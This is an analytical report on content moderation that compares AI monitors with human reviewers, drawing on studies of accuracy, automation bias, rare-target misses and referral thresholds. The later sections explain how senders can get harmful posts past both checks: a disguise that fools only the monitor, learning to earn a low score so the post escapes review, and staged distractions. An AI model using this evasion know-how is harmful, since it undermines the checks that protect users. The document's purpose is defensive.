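Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputed cases are inherently harder to decide. Their results support this for disputes between people, but not for the much more common disputes in which a person corrected a bot. In those, the text predicted the final decision better than it did in undisputed cases. A person, or a reasonably good model, could often see that the bot's keyword filter had made a mistake.

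"Inherently" is also too strong, because PVI depends on the model and its input. A comment that looks like trolling on its own may be plainly friendly in its thread, so a model that had the thread might find the case easy. Nobody disputed the decisions in the last row of the table, yet Llama did no better than guessing, which suggests that it was missing a lot of information. Moderators sometimes remove comments because the author's account is too new, or because they are removing a whole discussion, and neither reason appears in the comment.

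The score of 0.51 does not show that people judge such cases better. The last action in the log counts as the correct answer. If two moderators disagree and each acts once, only one of them matches it, so the moderators are "right" 50% of the time. That figure follows from how the researchers selected the cases, but it means that Llama was roughly as good a guide to the final decision as one of the moderators chosen at random. The moderators could also read the whole thread.

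### AI, moderators and users on the same comments

Researchers can measure who agrees with whom without assuming that any side is correct. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, did this with ten real comments from the news site AOL, two each for violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual content and the exposure of private information. OpenWeb, which runs the comment sections, supplied the original decisions of its AI system and paid moderators. It also asked 863 registered users whether each comment should stay up.

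The AI system published seven of the ten comments and held three for approval. The professional moderators approved five and blocked five. They agreed with the AI on six comments, blocked three that it had published and approved one that it had held. Both hate speech comments were among the four disagreements.

Users chose to leave comments up in 66% of their decisions. They agreed with the AI 65% of the time and with the professionals 54% of the time. Much of this difference reflects how many comments the AI and the professionals each published. Someone who approved 66% of comments at random would agree with the AI about 56% of the time, because it also published most of them, and with the professionals only 50% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was low in both cases, at 0.19 for users and the AI and 0.09 for users and the professionals.

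The users' reasons help explain the disagreement. In 35% of their decisions to leave a comment up, they said that it was toxic but not toxic enough to remove. A comparison that scored the professionals' decisions as correct would have counted these decisions as failures to recognise abuse, when the users had recognised it but set a higher threshold for removal.

Ten comments are too few to show whether the AI is generally closer to users than to professionals. The AI's decisions were also provisional, since a moderator checked the comments it published. Users saw each comment without the article or the conversation, which may have made some comments seem more or less hostile than they were. Barnoy does not conclude that the AI's decisions were better. Unlike users, professional moderators have to apply a company's rules consistently and consider legal risks.

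### What people and models both find difficult

In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) compared how much effort people and models put into the same choices. He showed 1,854 American adults pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The posts varied in slurs, swearing, subject, the author's race and gender, and the replies and likes received. Six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, judged the same pairs.

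People took 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, than when the posts differed in this respect. In the same cases, the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning. The correlation between a person's time and the amount a model wrote was only 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, but it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged the results for each combination of slurs. The same kinds of choice were thus difficult for models and people, but the length of a model's reasoning on one pair only weakly predicted how long a particular person would take over it.

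The models also agreed with the person less often on difficult pairs. When only one of the two posts contained a racist slur, the models chose the same post as the person in 84% to 97% of pairs. In the 20% of pairs that each model reasoned about longest, agreement fell to between 51% and 63%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The models were not necessarily wrong about the difficult pairs, because the choices had no correct answer. Two people might have disagreed just as often, but only one person judged each pair, so there is no human figure to compare the 51% to 63% with. The participants were also members of the public, so the experiment does not show how trained reviewers would have done.

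Unlike the Reddit test, this one gave people and models the same context, and at least one model seemed to use it. Three raters examined 200 summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. When the slurs in a pair were the same, the summaries were more likely to mention the subject, the replies and the number of likes. When a post contained a reclaimed slur, the summaries sometimes mentioned the author's apparent race. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but these summaries suggest that some of the poor results on Reddit came from the context the models were given.

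### Meta's replacement of its reviewers

Meta is the most important test of whether AI can replace reviewers, because it is so large and has already begun replacing them. In March 2026, it announced that it would rely less on contractors from companies such as Accenture to review posts, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). LLMs already handle about half of the moderation requests that people used to handle, and Meta planned to raise this share to more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

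Meta's claims about AI accuracy have become broader. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported that in 2025 the company said LLMs were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas". In March 2026, Meta said its systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation found more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It also said another system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

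In November, Meta said that its latest AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes overall than people when enforcing its rules and found 10% more of the actual violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes the statement, a response to a Guardian investigation, in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

Both percentages are relative to the reviewers' results, which Meta did not give. If reviewers found 700 of 1,000 violations and wrongly removed 100 harmless posts, the AI systems would find 770 violations and wrongly remove 87 posts. Precision would rise from 87.5% to 89.8% and recall from 70% to 77%, but the systems would still miss 230 violations.

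The employees who spoke to the Guardian said, by contrast, that the AI systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had lost a third or half of their staff, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in July that the only way to appeal against a mistaken ban was often through more AI. Meta's March announcement says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Both could be true if few users' appeals reach a person.

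Meta's figures and the employees' accounts can also both be accurate, because an average can hide large differences between languages. Suppose that 80% of the reviewers' mistakes were in major languages and 20% in smaller ones. If the AI systems made 25% fewer mistakes in the major languages and 35% more in the smaller ones, the total would be

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1.35 = 0.87,

which is 13% fewer mistakes overall. An employee who worked on one of the smaller languages would see the service get much worse.

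Neither side's evidence is strong. The employees described mistakes they knew about but did not compare error rates, and many of their colleagues had lost their jobs. Meta says its reason for the change is quality, but it also expects to save billions of dollars a year, according to the Financial Times report.

Meta did not say in its November statement or March announcement how many posts it tested, how it chose them or what it counted as a mistake. It also did not break down the overall result by language, country or type of violation. The March announcement says that Meta compares its systems with its "most experienced reviewers" before using them, but neither document makes clear which reviewers the 13% refers to. This matters because beating a small group of experts would be more impressive than beating the average contractor. Meta has published figures on the precision of its enforcement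 as a whole since the third quarter of 2025, but they combine software and people, so they can't show which is more accurate.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked for more information as soon as the company announced the change. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed possible benefits such as fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages that Meta has served poorly. They urged the company to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, which would reveal whether the employees are right.

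### When people decide what counts as correct

Most moderation tests score a model by how often it matches a human reviewer's verdicts. If the model is then compared with that same reviewer, the reviewer scores 100% by definition. Comparing the model with a second reviewer is fairer but does not remove the problem, because people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that two reviewers each misjudge 10% of posts, including 8% that they both misjudge. A model misjudges only 5%, all of them posts that both reviewers get right. If the first reviewer's verdicts count as correct, the second reviewer scores 96%, because the two share most of their mistakes. The model scores 85%, even though it makes half as many mistakes as the second reviewer, because it is also marked wrong on the 10% of posts that the first reviewer misjudged.

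The Zefr study is open to this objection, because the senior colleague who checked the labels presumably applied the policy the same way the reviewers did. But the objection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Gemini 2.0 Flash could only have been as precise as the reviewers if they had overlooked the subject in most of the videos it supposedly flagged by mistake, and examples such as the lawn care company suggest that many of its mistakes were real.

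The bias can also favour the machine. Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Such a model can outperform individual reviewers because it learns the usual verdict rather than each person's occasional mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But the model will also learn any mistake that most reviewers share, and if the same kind of reviewer supplies the answers for the test, the test will count that mistake as correct.

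Several kinds of test avoid or reduce the problem:

- **Known facts.** NIST knew which people in its photographs were wearing masks, so its correct answers did not depend on anyone's judgement. Testers who carry replica guns past a camera would know the answers too. This works for objects and identities, but not for deciding whether a joke is cruel.
- **Leaving one reviewer out.** Five reviewers judge every post. Each is scored against the majority of the other four, with ties set aside, and the model is scored against the same majorities. No reviewer helps to set the answers used to score them, although mistakes that all five share still count against the model.
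- **A blind panel.** Independent experts judge the cases without knowing which verdict came from a person and which from a model. They should also have more information than either, such as the full conversation and the author's explanation.
- **Agreement alone.** Barnoy and Davidson measured how often people and models reached the same verdict without scoring either as correct. This shows where they differ, but not which of them is right.

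A blind panel only has to judge the posts on which the reviewer and the model disagree. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the post doesn't affect which of them makes fewer mistakes. Suppose they judge 10,000 posts and disagree on 1,000. If the panel sides with the model on 560 and with the reviewer on 440, the model has made 120 fewer mistakes. The 10,000 posts have to include ones that nobody flagged, or the test will miss harmful posts that only the reviewer or only the model would have caught.

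Meta has not said whether it used a panel like this. Without revealing any users' posts, it could publish the number of disagreements in each language, how often the panel took each side, and how often panel members disagreed with one another. The two researchers who judged the models' disputes in ModerationBench often disagreed about which decision was better. If experts are that divided, a small lead for either side may depend mostly on who was on the panel.

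## What do trained reviewers use that the models lack, and where do they fail?

When a reviewer makes a better decision than a model, the reviewer may have had more information at the time or may have judged the same information better. To get more information, a moderator can open the whole thread or check an account's history, and a camera operator can replay the footage, switch to another camera or phone someone at the scene.

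Judgement means working out what those facts imply. It includes knowing a community's customs, inferring why someone posted something, noticing that a case fits no known category, and seeing when a rule's wording doesn't match its purpose. For example, a rule against pictures of dead bodies covers a museum's photograph of an Egyptian mummy, but most moderators would realise that nobody meant it to.

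A platform can fix a model's lack of information by connecting it to more data, but to fix poor judgement it needs a better model or a person.

### How an experiment could separate information from judgement

Researchers could have reviewers and a model judge the same posts twice, first with the post alone and then with everything a reviewer normally sees. Suppose this produced the following accuracy figures:

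| Judge | Post alone | Post, thread, account history and full policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 74% | 90% |
| Model | 70% | 82% |

If the reviewers normally have all the information and the model has only the post, the reviewers lead by 20 percentage points, 90% to 70%. Giving the model the same information cuts the lead to 8 points, and that remainder reflects judgement. The extra information was useful, since it raised the reviewers' own score from 74% to 90%. If the model had stayed at 70% with that information, that would also have been a failure of judgement.

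The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 run this experiment only on models. *VASTU* (2026) tested whether models could recognise the comments that a Reddit community values, which is a different task from finding violations. Every model did better when it was also shown the parent comment, but adding a description of the community sometimes made the results worse. With both, GPT-4o reached an AUC of only 0.62, while two much smaller classifiers trained on local examples scored 0.71 and 0.74.

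These results make it harder to separate information from judgement. The local classifiers had apparently learned something about each community's taste that the description left out. A moderator's feel for local custom may likewise consist partly of thousands of remembered cases, which a model could learn from too. But GPT-4o is an old model, and the comparison includes no score for human moderators.

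An even older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did not improve significantly when given users' posting histories, forum rules and article titles, according to *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments* (2025). *Assessing and Refining ChatGPT's Performance in Identifying Targeting and Inappropriate Language* (2025) used a cleaner design, which kept the comment the same and changed only the information given to ChatGPT. But the comparison covered only 14 threads, and the extra information included labels showing whether comments targeted someone, which a working monitor would not normally have.

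Some indirect evidence suggests that judgement matters. In Zefr's test, Gemini had each video and its accompanying text but still raised far more false alarms than the professional reviewers. Missing facts about the videos can't easily explain the difference, but the reviewers' training in the policy might.

Even the full experiment would not test the skill of deciding which facts are worth looking up, because the reviewers and the model would both receive a complete file. To measure that skill, researchers would have to let both request information themselves.

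### How camera operators and moderators learn

A camera operator's main skill may be knowing where to look. On single clips, trained operators have only sometimes done better than other people. Peng, Burling and colleagues (2024), in *Patterns of saliency and semantic features*, cite two studies in which operators and novices predicted trouble equally well, and another in which the operators did better.

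Control room operators have a different task, because they have to choose among many cameras. Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2013), in *Looking for trouble*, recorded the eye movements of two police operators in Dundee during real shifts. A wall of 47 monitors displayed about 100 camera feeds, but the operators spent more than 90% of their time looking at a separate screen where they could call up one camera at a time. They watched nightclubs closely at night and seldom in mid-morning.

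This strategy makes sense, because people are poor at watching many screens at once. In an older experiment described by Stainer and colleagues, participants detected 84% of suspicious events when they watched nine prison monitors but only 64% when they watched sixteen. But an operator who watches the expected places will miss trouble elsewhere. Stainer and colleagues' own study covered only two operators and six 15-minute recordings, so it can't show whether the operators' choices led them to more crimes.

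Operators learn mostly by practice. The 11 in the study by Peng and colleagues had watched an average of roughly 10,000 hours of footage, but only four had any formal training in spotting suspicious behaviour, and most of that training came from co-workers.

Experience also seems to make operators agree more with one another. Howard, Troscianko and colleagues (2013), in *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes*, showed the same 40 clips to 11 trained operators and 33 students. The operators were more similar to each other than the students were, both in where they looked and in how they rated the clips, although the two groups rated the clips as equally suspicious on average. The result for ratings is less secure than the one for gaze because it appears to rest on the range between the highest and lowest rating, which tends to be wider in a larger group. Operators who agree may also make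 the same mistakes.

There is less direct evidence about how moderators learn. According to *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), researchers rarely question moderators themselves, partly because of how the industry is set up. Alipour and colleagues cite research in which moderators applied rules that seemed clear differently depending on a user's history, the user's apparent intent and the dynamics of the community. They also cite a finding that approved and removed comments can look very similar. Content workers interviewed for *AURA* (2024) said they need skills including expertise in particular harms, the ability to investigate and interpret nuances of language, and empathy.

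### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more submarines the longer they watched their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory, where observers watched a clock-like hand for two hours and reported when it made a double jump. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. According to the review *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove this decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

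Experts doing their real jobs don't always show the same decline. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The 360 experts who read them set their own pace and chose their own breaks. The share of cancers they detected did not fall over 200 consecutive cases, which usually took more than two hours. They also became faster, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms.

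A moderator who can set the pace is in a similar position, because each post stays on the screen until the moderator decides. A camera operator is more like a radar observer, because a fight goes on whether or not anyone is watching. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only two earlier studies of radar operators at work, and performance declined in one but not the other.

Even an attentive operator can miss something obvious. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, asked 171 people to describe any suspicious behaviour in footage of an alley where a group argued, made an apparent drug deal and stole a bicycle. A woman also appeared in the background for nine seconds. She either left a suspicious parcel or was dressed as a pirate with a parrot on her shoulder. Overall, 66% of the viewers failed to notice her. The miss rate was 79% for the pirate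 and 55% for the parcel. About half of the viewers were soldiers who monitored cameras as part of their duties, but their experience did not make them more likely to notice her.

All 20 people who knew there was something to look for found the woman, so she was not hard to see. The tendency to miss what one isn't looking for is especially useful to someone who wants to mislead a human reviewer, since a staged argument at one end of a street could distract the reviewer from a theft at the other. An AI monitor that scans the whole picture for parcels would not be distracted in this way.

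### Why people miss rare items

People miss a larger share of harmful items when those items are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage search by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, which Näsholm and colleagues describe, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

The effect also appeared in a hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to radiologists' normal work over nine months, so about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful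 in the clinic, where they thought the mammograms came from real patients.

The usual explanation is that people raise their threshold for reporting a target when they expect to find none. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change consistently. Professional experience made no reliable difference. The average effect may be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report stronger effects.

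A higher threshold may explain only part of the rise in missed cancers, from 12% in the laboratory to 30% in the clinic. The radiologists' false-alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. In the bell-curve model from the first section, that change in threshold would have raised misses only to about 17%. The rest of the rise suggests that the radiologists were also worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the clinic, although 100 mammograms are too few for a precise estimate.

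Lapses of attention could produce this pattern. Someone whose attention lapses reports fewer targets and raises fewer false alarms. According to *The vigilance decrement*, this is hard to distinguish from a higher threshold combined with poorer discrimination. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 members of the public and attributed most missed rare targets to such lapses.

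A monitor can reduce the problem by selecting which posts people review. In the earlier example of 100,000 posts, this raised the share of harmful posts among those reviewed from 0.1% to 7%. However, many of the experiments that found the effect used rates of 2% to 5%, not far below 7%, so reviewers would probably still miss more harmful posts than they would if such posts were common.

The low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets that rarely appear, is one of the most serious human failings with misleading input, because a new disguise is rare at first. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues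 cite an undercover operation in which professional airport screeners missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives, though that figure alone does not separate misses due to the rarity of weapons from misses due to how well the testers hid them.

With ambiguous input, rarity can have the opposite effect. In experiments described by Caruso and colleagues, people sorted items along a continuous scale without feedback. As clear examples of a category became rarer, they began to include items they had previously left out. A moderator who seldom sees a real threat might similarly start to treat harsh criticism as one. Telling people after each decision whether they were right kept the category from widening, but it also made them more likely to miss rare targets. The choice of feedback therefore has to depend on which error is more likely.

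### Accepting the machine's suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

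| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience only partly protected the radiologists from the AI's errors. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found that it fully protected very experienced readers. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm on a brain scan, the share of ratings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each figure comes from only 30 ratings.

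Such experiments may overstate the problem for people doing their usual work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. AI advice can also do more good than harm. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct AI feedback raised the accuracy of people reading X-rays by 13.4 percentage points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

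Less evidence comes from content moderation itself, although *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which moderators relied too much on algorithmic suggestions. The closest comparison is an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably. A review tool that needs one click to accept a suggestion and five to overrule it would encourage the bias. People can resist it, as the district's staff did when they cancelled the alert at Kenwood.

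Automation bias matters for misleading input because it allows one disguise to defeat two checks. Suppose that a reviewer sees every post along with the monitor's verdict. The monitor misses a share *m* of harmful posts, the reviewer would miss a share *h* of those when judging independently, and the reviewer accepts a share *a* of the monitor's "harmless" verdicts without checking. The share of harmful posts that gets past both is

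*m* × (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*).

If *m* and *h* are both 20% and the reviewer checks everything, 4% of posts get through. If the reviewer accepts half of the verdicts unchecked, 12% do. Now suppose someone finds a disguise that the monitor misses 90% of the time but that is no harder for a person to recognise. A reviewer who checks everything would let through 18% of these posts, while one who accepts half of the verdicts unchecked would let through 54%. The sender can therefore get most of these posts past the reviewer with a disguise that works only on the monitor.

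### When reviewers disagree

For ambiguous input, disagreement between reviewers is a bigger problem than fatigue or rarity. Two reviewers can both notice a post and pay attention to it, yet reach different verdicts. *Venire* (2024) argues that differences of opinion within a moderation team are unavoidable and even useful, and that the problem is that teams usually have time for only one person to decide each case. The outcome then depends on who opens it.

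The Venire system learns from past decisions which cases are likely to divide a team of moderators, and sends those cases to a panel. In a trial, moderators resolved difficult cases more confidently with it, but that doesn't show their decisions were better.

A panel corrects individual slips much better than it settles differences of opinion. If 90% of a team would remove a post, a moderator chosen at random leaves it up 10% of the time, while a majority of three leaves it up about 3% of the time. If only 60% would remove it, the figures are 40% and 35%, so the two extra moderators make little difference. This calculation assumes the three vote separately. Discussion might do more, and Neumann and colleagues count deliberation and appeals among the ways moderators work out what a community's values require.

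### How the work harms reviewers

Reviewers also suffer from what they have to look at. The content workers interviewed for *AURA* described exposure to hate speech, child sexual abuse material and violent extremism. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) concludes that the psychological effects of this work remain largely unrecognised and uncompensated.

It is hard to tell how much of reviewers' distress comes from the material and how much from working conditions. A fair test would compare moderators with people who do similar work without disturbing content. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) includes such a comparison, but its American sample had only 19 moderators and 26 people in data labelling or technical support. If distress drives experienced reviewers to leave, the platform loses their knowledge of local customs and past cases.

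One way to protect reviewers is to blur the images they check. Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018), in *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, had online workers classify blurred images to find out how little detail a person needs to recognise an objectionable one. Blurring may work well for obvious pornography or gore. It is less suitable for an ambiguous picture, where the verdict may depend on a facial expression, a uniform or a few words on a sign that the reviewer has to see clearly.

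## When should a monitor pass a case to a person?

Reviewing a case takes a trained moderator's time and may expose them to disturbing material, so a monitor should refer a case only when review is likely to prevent a mistake that would do more harm. A short calculation can identify these cases, provided the monitor's probabilities are right. It also shows why deliberately misleading posts tend to escape review.

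### The referral rule

Let *p* be the probability that a post is harmful, *a* the cost of a false alarm, *b* the cost of a miss and *r* the cost of a review, all in the same unit. If the monitor leaves the post up, the expected cost is *pb*. If it removes the post, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a*. A monitor that has to decide alone should choose the cheaper action. If reviewers are always right, referral costs only *r*, so the monitor should refer the post when

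min(*pb*, (1 − *p*)*a*) > *r*.

Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rules, and suppose that a false alarm counts as a loss of 10, a miss as 40 and a review as 2. Leaving the post up has a higher expected loss than a review when *p* is above 2/40, or 0.05. Removing it has a higher expected loss than a review when 1 − *p* is above 2/10, so when *p* is below 0.8. The monitor should therefore refer posts with *p* between 0.05 and 0.8 to a person, leave up those below and remove those above.

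| Probability of harm | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 9.8 | Leave up |
| 0.1 | 4 | 9 | Refer |
| 0.2 | 8 | 8 | Refer |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5 | Refer |
| 0.9 | 36 | 1 | Remove |

Human review reduces the expected loss most at a probability of 0.2, where both automatic actions have an expected loss of 8. At 0.5 the answer is less certain, but removing the post limits the expected loss to 5. Muric and Minton show that a team with a fixed review budget should read the cases closest to 0.5, but that result assumes the two errors are equally bad.

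Few platforms could quantify the harm caused by a missed post. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) limits error rates instead. It picks the two thresholds that send the fewest posts to reviewers while the monitor automatically allows at most 5% of hateful posts and wrongly flags at most 10% of the others. On ordinary traffic, where nearly all posts are harmless, the second limit would permit about 10,000 false alarms per 100,000 posts.

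### When reviewers make mistakes

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, add the reviewer's own errors to the cost of referral. If a reviewer is wrong with probability *e*, whether or not the post is harmful, referral costs

*r* + *e*(*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

With the same costs as before, the range of posts worth referring shrinks quickly.

| Reviewer's error rate | Refer when *p* is between |
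|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 and 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.08 and 0.54 |
| 20% | 0.12 and 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.16 and 0.26 |

The upper limit falls fastest because a reviewer who mistakenly restores a harmful post causes a loss of 40, while an automatic removal risks a loss of only 10. If reviewers are wrong more than 37.5% of the time, no post is worth referring.

Yu and colleagues tested their rule on a task far from moderation, predicting from weather and river flow whether the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. The model was right on 92.7% of days overall and on about 93% of the days that the rule referred to reviewers. Referral can raise accuracy only if reviewers are more accurate than the model on the cases they receive. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

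The simulated reviewers made mistakes at random. Real reviewers probably make more mistakes on ambiguous cases, which are the ones a monitor refers to them. A platform should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy on referred cases, since their accuracy on all posts may be much higher.

### Calibration and confident errors

The rule needs calibrated probabilities: about 90% of the posts with a score of 0.9 should be harmful. The commercial model in Yadav's test fell far short of this. For comments that it scored at 97%, an average of 49% of raters said they were toxic. If 49% was the true chance of harm, automatic removal would cost an average of 5.1 per post, more than twice the cost of a review.

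An operator can correct such scores by labelling a sample of posts, finding what share is harmful at each score and using that share as the new probability. When Yu and colleagues deliberately made a classifier overconfident, re-estimating its chance of error from labelled cases cut the average daily cost from 1.478 to 0.566, counting one review as 1. For their main classifier, a more elaborate estimator that combined six kinds of warning sign ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence but led to higher costs, 0.567 against 0.416.

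Calibration gives little protection against misleading input because it describes an average. Suppose a monitor gives 1,000 posts a score of 0.02 and 20 of them are harmful. The score is perfectly calibrated, but someone may have disguised all 20 harmful posts. The rule refers none of them, because the expected harm from leaving each one up appears to be only 0.8. A sender who learns how to get a score of 0.02 can therefore avoid review. Lowering the threshold enough to catch these posts would require reviewers to read 50 posts for each harmful one.

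### Letting the monitor abstain

A monitor can abstain, giving no verdict and leaving the case to a person. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this on fact-checking. It used the AI's rating when the AI's confidence was high enough and the majority vote of human raters otherwise. The combination was right 89.3% of the time, better than either the AI or the raters alone. On the cases left to people, a single rater was right about 75% of the time and a majority about 85%, so part of the gain came from asking several people.

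Low confidence is a poor guide when the input differs from the training data. Yu and colleagues applied their river model to ten other monitoring stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, but the rule based on confidence alone referred only 8% to 36% of days to reviewers. They also tried a separate check for unfamiliar data, which referred every day at every station. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers were always right and had unlimited time. The check detected that the data were unfamiliar but could not identify the days on which the model was wrong.

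Such a check might catch a strange new spelling, but it would probably miss a complaint written as a compliment, because that resembles thousands of ordinary posts.

### Showing the monitor more context

More context can make a case clear enough for the monitor to decide without a person. In the earlier gym example, 300 of 1,000 fights that looked alike were assaults. With the costs used here, the monitor should refer all 1,000, at a total cost of 2,000. If it also has the gym's timetable, the probability of assault is 4% during classes and 89% outside them. Both figures fall outside the referral range, so the monitor can decide every case itself. It misses 30 assaults and raises 35 false alarms, for a total cost of 1,550. This reduction depends on the timetable being right. An operator who considered 30 missed assaults unacceptable would have to set a higher cost for a miss.

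With real comments, extra context helped some of the models described in the previous section but not others. Sometimes the missing fact isn't in the conversation either. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes an Instagram video celebrating the Holocaust in which a juice-box emoji stood for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A longer thread would help only a model that had learned the code or could infer it.

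### When reviewers run out of time

Reviewers may not be able to read every post between 0.05 and 0.8, especially if someone floods the queue. They should then start with the posts where a review saves the most, which has the same effect as raising *r*. If they have time only for posts where a review saves more than 3, *r* is effectively 5 and the range narrows to 0.125–0.5.

The damage from missing a harmful post also depends on how many people will see it. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats the damage from leaving such a post in the queue as proportional to its future views, which nobody knows when the post arrives. A post that seems unimportant at first may spread widely within hours, so the platform has to keep updating the order of the queue.

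Tonneau and colleagues simulated a queue like this for hate speech on Twitter. They ranked tweets by predicted hatefulness and by engagement in the first ten minutes, and assumed that moderators read from the top. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, reviews prevented an average of only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. About 1,000 moderators were enough to greatly reduce this engagement in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many, partly because the classifier ranked Arabic tweets less well.

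### Random audits of unflagged posts

An operator has to review a random sample of unflagged posts to estimate how many harmful posts a monitor passes with confidence. Under the referral rule, these reviews are never justified. If 0.29% of posts are harmful, which was the average rate of hate speech in Tonneau's sample, a review costs 2 and prevents an expected loss of 0.12. But the reviews can reveal new ways of disguising harmful posts, and the operator can use the resulting labels to recalibrate the monitor's scores.

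If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen posts and find nothing harmful, the true rate of harmful posts is probably below 0.1%, provided the reviewers can recognise disguised ones. The same sample would contain only about 30 posts in a language that makes up 1% of traffic, so less common languages need separate samples.

Tonneau and colleagues in effect audited Twitter from outside. They randomly sampled from all public tweets posted on one day in September 2022, whether or not Twitter had flagged them, and checked five months later which were still online. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still up, and Twitter had removed hateful tweets only slightly more often than other tweets. No one could have learned this from Twitter's records of flagged posts. The study is good evidence that random samples expose misses, but it doesn't show that a platform will act on them.

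### Asking reviewers to judge first

A referral is worth less if the reviewer simply accepts the monitor's verdict, a form of automation bias. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) measured this among people who checked AI-generated product advertisements for faults. Reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's findings about how the product looked. The AI's precision was only 0.46 when measured against labels from people who had not seen the findings.

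Seeing the AI's findings also made reviewers agree more. Of two people who worked without them, one marked far fewer scenes as faulty than the other. With the findings visible, the same person marked 59% of scenes, close to the 64% that colleagues marked. An operator could be wrong to take this agreement as a sign of accuracy, because the reviewers had all seen the same suggestions. But the study involved only a handful of reviewers, and those who worked without the AI may have missed real faults that it found.

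One remedy is to record the reviewer's verdict before revealing the monitor's. In the previous section's example of a successful disguise, this should cut the share of posts that get through from 54% to about 18%, unless reviewers change their minds when they learn what the monitor decided. It takes longer, though, and reviewers who ignore the monitor will miss some good advice.

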